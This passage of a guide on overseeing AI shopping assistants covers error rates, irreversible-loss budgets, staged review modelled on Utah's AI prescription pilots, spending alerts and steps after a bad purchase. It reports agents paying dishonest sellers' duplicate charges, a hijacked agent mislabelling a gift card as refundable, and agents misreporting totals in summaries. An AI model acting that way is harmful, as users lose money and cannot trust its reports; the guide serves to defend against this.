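A new model can have a different error rate from the old one. Chen and colleagues found that when sellers asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 77% of the tasks with dishonest sellers, and Fable 5.2 passed 96%. An update may well make the assistant safer, but the old model's record isn't evidence that it has.

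An agent's record with one kind of purchase also doesn't carry over to new kinds. Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks that tested whether it could buy data within a budget, but only 7 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. Similarly, a user can learn little about how an agent will choose a hotel from a hundred renewals at a fixed price.

Finally, the rule limits how often mistakes happen but not how much they cost. A 3% error rate means an expected loss of at most $0.60 on a $20 purchase and $45 on a $1,500 holiday. After a hundred small purchases, the user still can't rule out a mistake that happens once in 1,000 purchases and costs $2,000.

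Putting both the upper bound and a worst-case attack rate into the expected-loss formula would be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5%. A central estimate, such as Laplace's rule of succession, is better for the formula. The rule gives 1 / (*n* + 2), or about 1% after 100 clean purchases, which would reduce the cost of mistakes under a $200 limit from $2.40 to about $0.80 a month.

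### Separate limits for what the user can undo

Two $90 purchases can carry very different risks if the user can return only one of them. Mohammadi proposes giving agents a budget for irreversible loss. Each action reduces the budget by the amount that could not be refunded or recovered. A purchase of *v* dollars with a recoverable share *r* reduces it by *v* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose the user could recover 80% of the price of the birthday present but nothing on the domain or the train. The errands cost $160, of which $120 is irreversible: $10 for the present, $20 for the domain and $90 for the train. If the train fare were 90% refundable, the irreversible part would fall to $39.

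| Kind of purchase | What the user can recover | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goods from a shop that accepts returns | Most of the price, perhaps less postage | A small monthly limit at named shops |
| Renewal of an existing subscription | Often only future payments | A card locked to the seller, with a limit just above the known price |
| New subscription | Little or nothing during a minimum term | Approve each one, counting the whole term |
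| Non-refundable travel | Usually nothing | Approve each one, with a single-use card |
| Bank transfers, gift cards and cryptocurrency sent to other people | Usually nothing | Barred |

Transfers should stay blocked however well the assistant behaves. Their main danger comes from attackers, and a clean record is almost no evidence that the assistant is safe from them. A prefunded wallet with $5 for data purchases is a reasonable exception.

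The agent mustn't decide which category a purchase belongs to, because a hijacked agent could describe a gift card as refundable. In Mohammadi's design, trusted software assigns the category and charges anything it doesn't recognise at the highest rate that could apply. Counting on a refund also makes sense only if the purchase was an honest mistake, since the user can't return a vase that an attacker has had sent to a stranger. The card limit should therefore still apply to the full price, while how easily a purchase can be reversed should determine how closely the user reviews it.

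Separate spending limits also need an overall limit. Mohammadi simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a cap of $50,000 per order, in a company willing to risk $250,000 in total. When a price alert prompted them to buy at the same time, every order was within its cap, but the irreversible loss averaged 2.4 times what the company was willing to risk. The figures are invented, but a user who gives an assistant five cards with separate limits faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

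### How Utah loosens review of AI prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Physicians initially approve every prescription before the AI issues it, later review prescriptions afterwards, and eventually check a sample. Two earlier schemes for renewing prescriptions follow the same pattern. The table draws on ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and that office's summary of its agreement with Legion.

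| Pilot | Approval before issue | Review of every case afterwards | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, acne treatments | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% each month |
| Doctronic, common medicines | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion, psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |

Nolla can move to the next stage only with 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Legion needs agreement above 98% in its first stage and above 99% in its second. If 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% by the 3/*n* rule. Accounts of the later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples, while ABC News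 describes reviews at least weekly and then monthly samples.

The pilots have several features worth copying. Doctronic was still in its first stage after about three months, so it didn't get more freedom just because time had passed. Its AI can never renew controlled drugs, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Nolla's AI can choose only from approved treatments, and the company's medical adviser told KSL (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*) that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. A user can run a small test of their own by having the assistant prepare ten purchases without paying for them.

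People tend to loosen review out of habit. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions, according to Anthropic data in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Some of that trust may be justified, but users can switch approval off without checking the agent's past work.

Users also have reasons to be more cautious with an assistant than Utah is with Nolla. A physician can examine the patient's photographs and answers, while a shopper often sees only what the agent reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs, whereas Google and Link hold the user responsible for an agent's mistaken purchases. Nolla's pilot is also too new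 to show whether its schedule works.

### A schedule for an assistant

The schedule below adapts Utah's stages to shopping and applies separately to each kind of purchase. Its thresholds are judgements based on the 10% and 3% bounds.

| Stage | Review | Spending allowed without approval | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user approves every purchase | $0 | 30 clean purchases, each checked against the receipt |
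| 2 | The agent buys from named shops, and the user checks every receipt within a week | $50 a month | 100 clean purchases in total |
| 3 | The user checks every amount, and a random tenth of purchases in full | $200 a month | None |

The limits in the third column cover all kinds of purchases combined. New subscriptions and non-refundable travel stay at stage 1. A user with only three errands a month may never leave stage 1, which means giving three approvals a month. The schedule is more useful to a household that buys groceries and refills every few days.

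Under this schedule, the assistant never gets a permanent $2,000 limit, however good its record. If the user wants it to book a $1,500 flight, they can create a single-use card for the airline, approve the booking and let the card close.

Checking a sample of purchases saves time but catches few rare mistakes. If 3 of 100 purchases are wrong, checking 10 at random has a 27% chance of finding any of them. The user, or software the agent can't influence, should pick the sample.

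Whether a full check is worthwhile depends on the price. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) reports that the median payment by an agent was $0.007 and that one human review cost 143 times as much, or about $1. Checking every payment that small makes no sense. At a 3% error rate, a $1 check that catches every mistake pays for itself above about $33 if the purchase is non-refundable, and above about $67 if the user would recover half the money. That supports having the user approve the $90 train ticket but not every $12 refill. Since people miss some mistakes, the real thresholds are higher.

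The user should tighten review when any of these things happens:

- The agent buys the wrong item, date or quantity. That kind of purchase returns to stage 1, and the count starts again.
- The agent reports a total that doesn't match the receipt, even by a few dollars. Everything returns to stage 1, because the user relies on those reports.
- The company changes the model, or the user gives the assistant a new tool. The count starts again for every kind of purchase.
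- An unfamiliar delivery address, unexplained charge or unexpected password reset appears. The user should stop the assistant and investigate.

### Alerts and monthly checks

The card issuer should send an alert to the user's phone for every authorisation, including declined ones. Repeated declined charges may mean that the agent is stuck in a loop or that a thief is testing the card. Alerts usually come too late to stop the current loss, but they can help the user prevent the next one. Mohammadi tested a switch that stopped all the agents once their losses reached the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the switch received information instantly and reached 2.2 times the limit when the information was delayed.

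Once a month, the user should compare their requests, the shops' receipts and the card statement. The statement has to come directly from the issuer, since an assistant that made a mistake may repeat it in its summary. The user should look for charges without a receipt, two charges for one request, prices above the advertised one and refunds that haven't arrived. They should check any other cards and accounts the assistant can access the same way, along with the bill for the AI model.

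Duplicate charges and inflated prices deserve the most attention because they accounted for 112 of the 141 successful scams that Chen and colleagues recorded. Agents paid in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for a second payment. Ordinary code can catch both problems by comparing each new charge with past receipts and the listed price, ideally before the agent pays.

Checking the seller's identity doesn't help with these because, as Srivastava and Paul note, a genuine seller can deliver a genuine service and still charge too much. When they tuned their fraud detection to limit false alarms, it did no better than chance on eight of 20 types of fraud, so such software may not notice an overcharge.

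### What to do after a bad purchase

The order matters because a pending payment may soon become final, and an attacker may still have access.

1. Pause the card in the issuer's app, then stop the assistant's whole task. The pause works even if the assistant doesn't respond, although payments the issuer has already authorised may still go through.
2. If an outsider may be involved, disconnect the assistant from email. On another device, change the email password first. Then end open sessions, delete unfamiliar inbox rules and secure any shop or bank account the assistant could reach.
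3. Ask the shop to cancel the order before it ships the goods or collects the money, and get the answer in writing.
4. Save the original request, the agent's activity log, the product page, the receipt and any mandate before deleting anything.
5. Report an unauthorised payment to the bank immediately, without waiting for the shop to reply. If the complaint is about the goods, contact the bank once the shop refuses a refund. Describe the agent's part truthfully, and tell the bank if the assistant may no longer make payments.
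6. Find out what went wrong before reactivating the card, and start again at stage 1.

If the agent has booked the wrong Saturday, the user can skip the second step and contact the railway straight away. If a stranger has received the vase, the user should secure the email account before arguing with the shop, because the attacker may be able to place another order.
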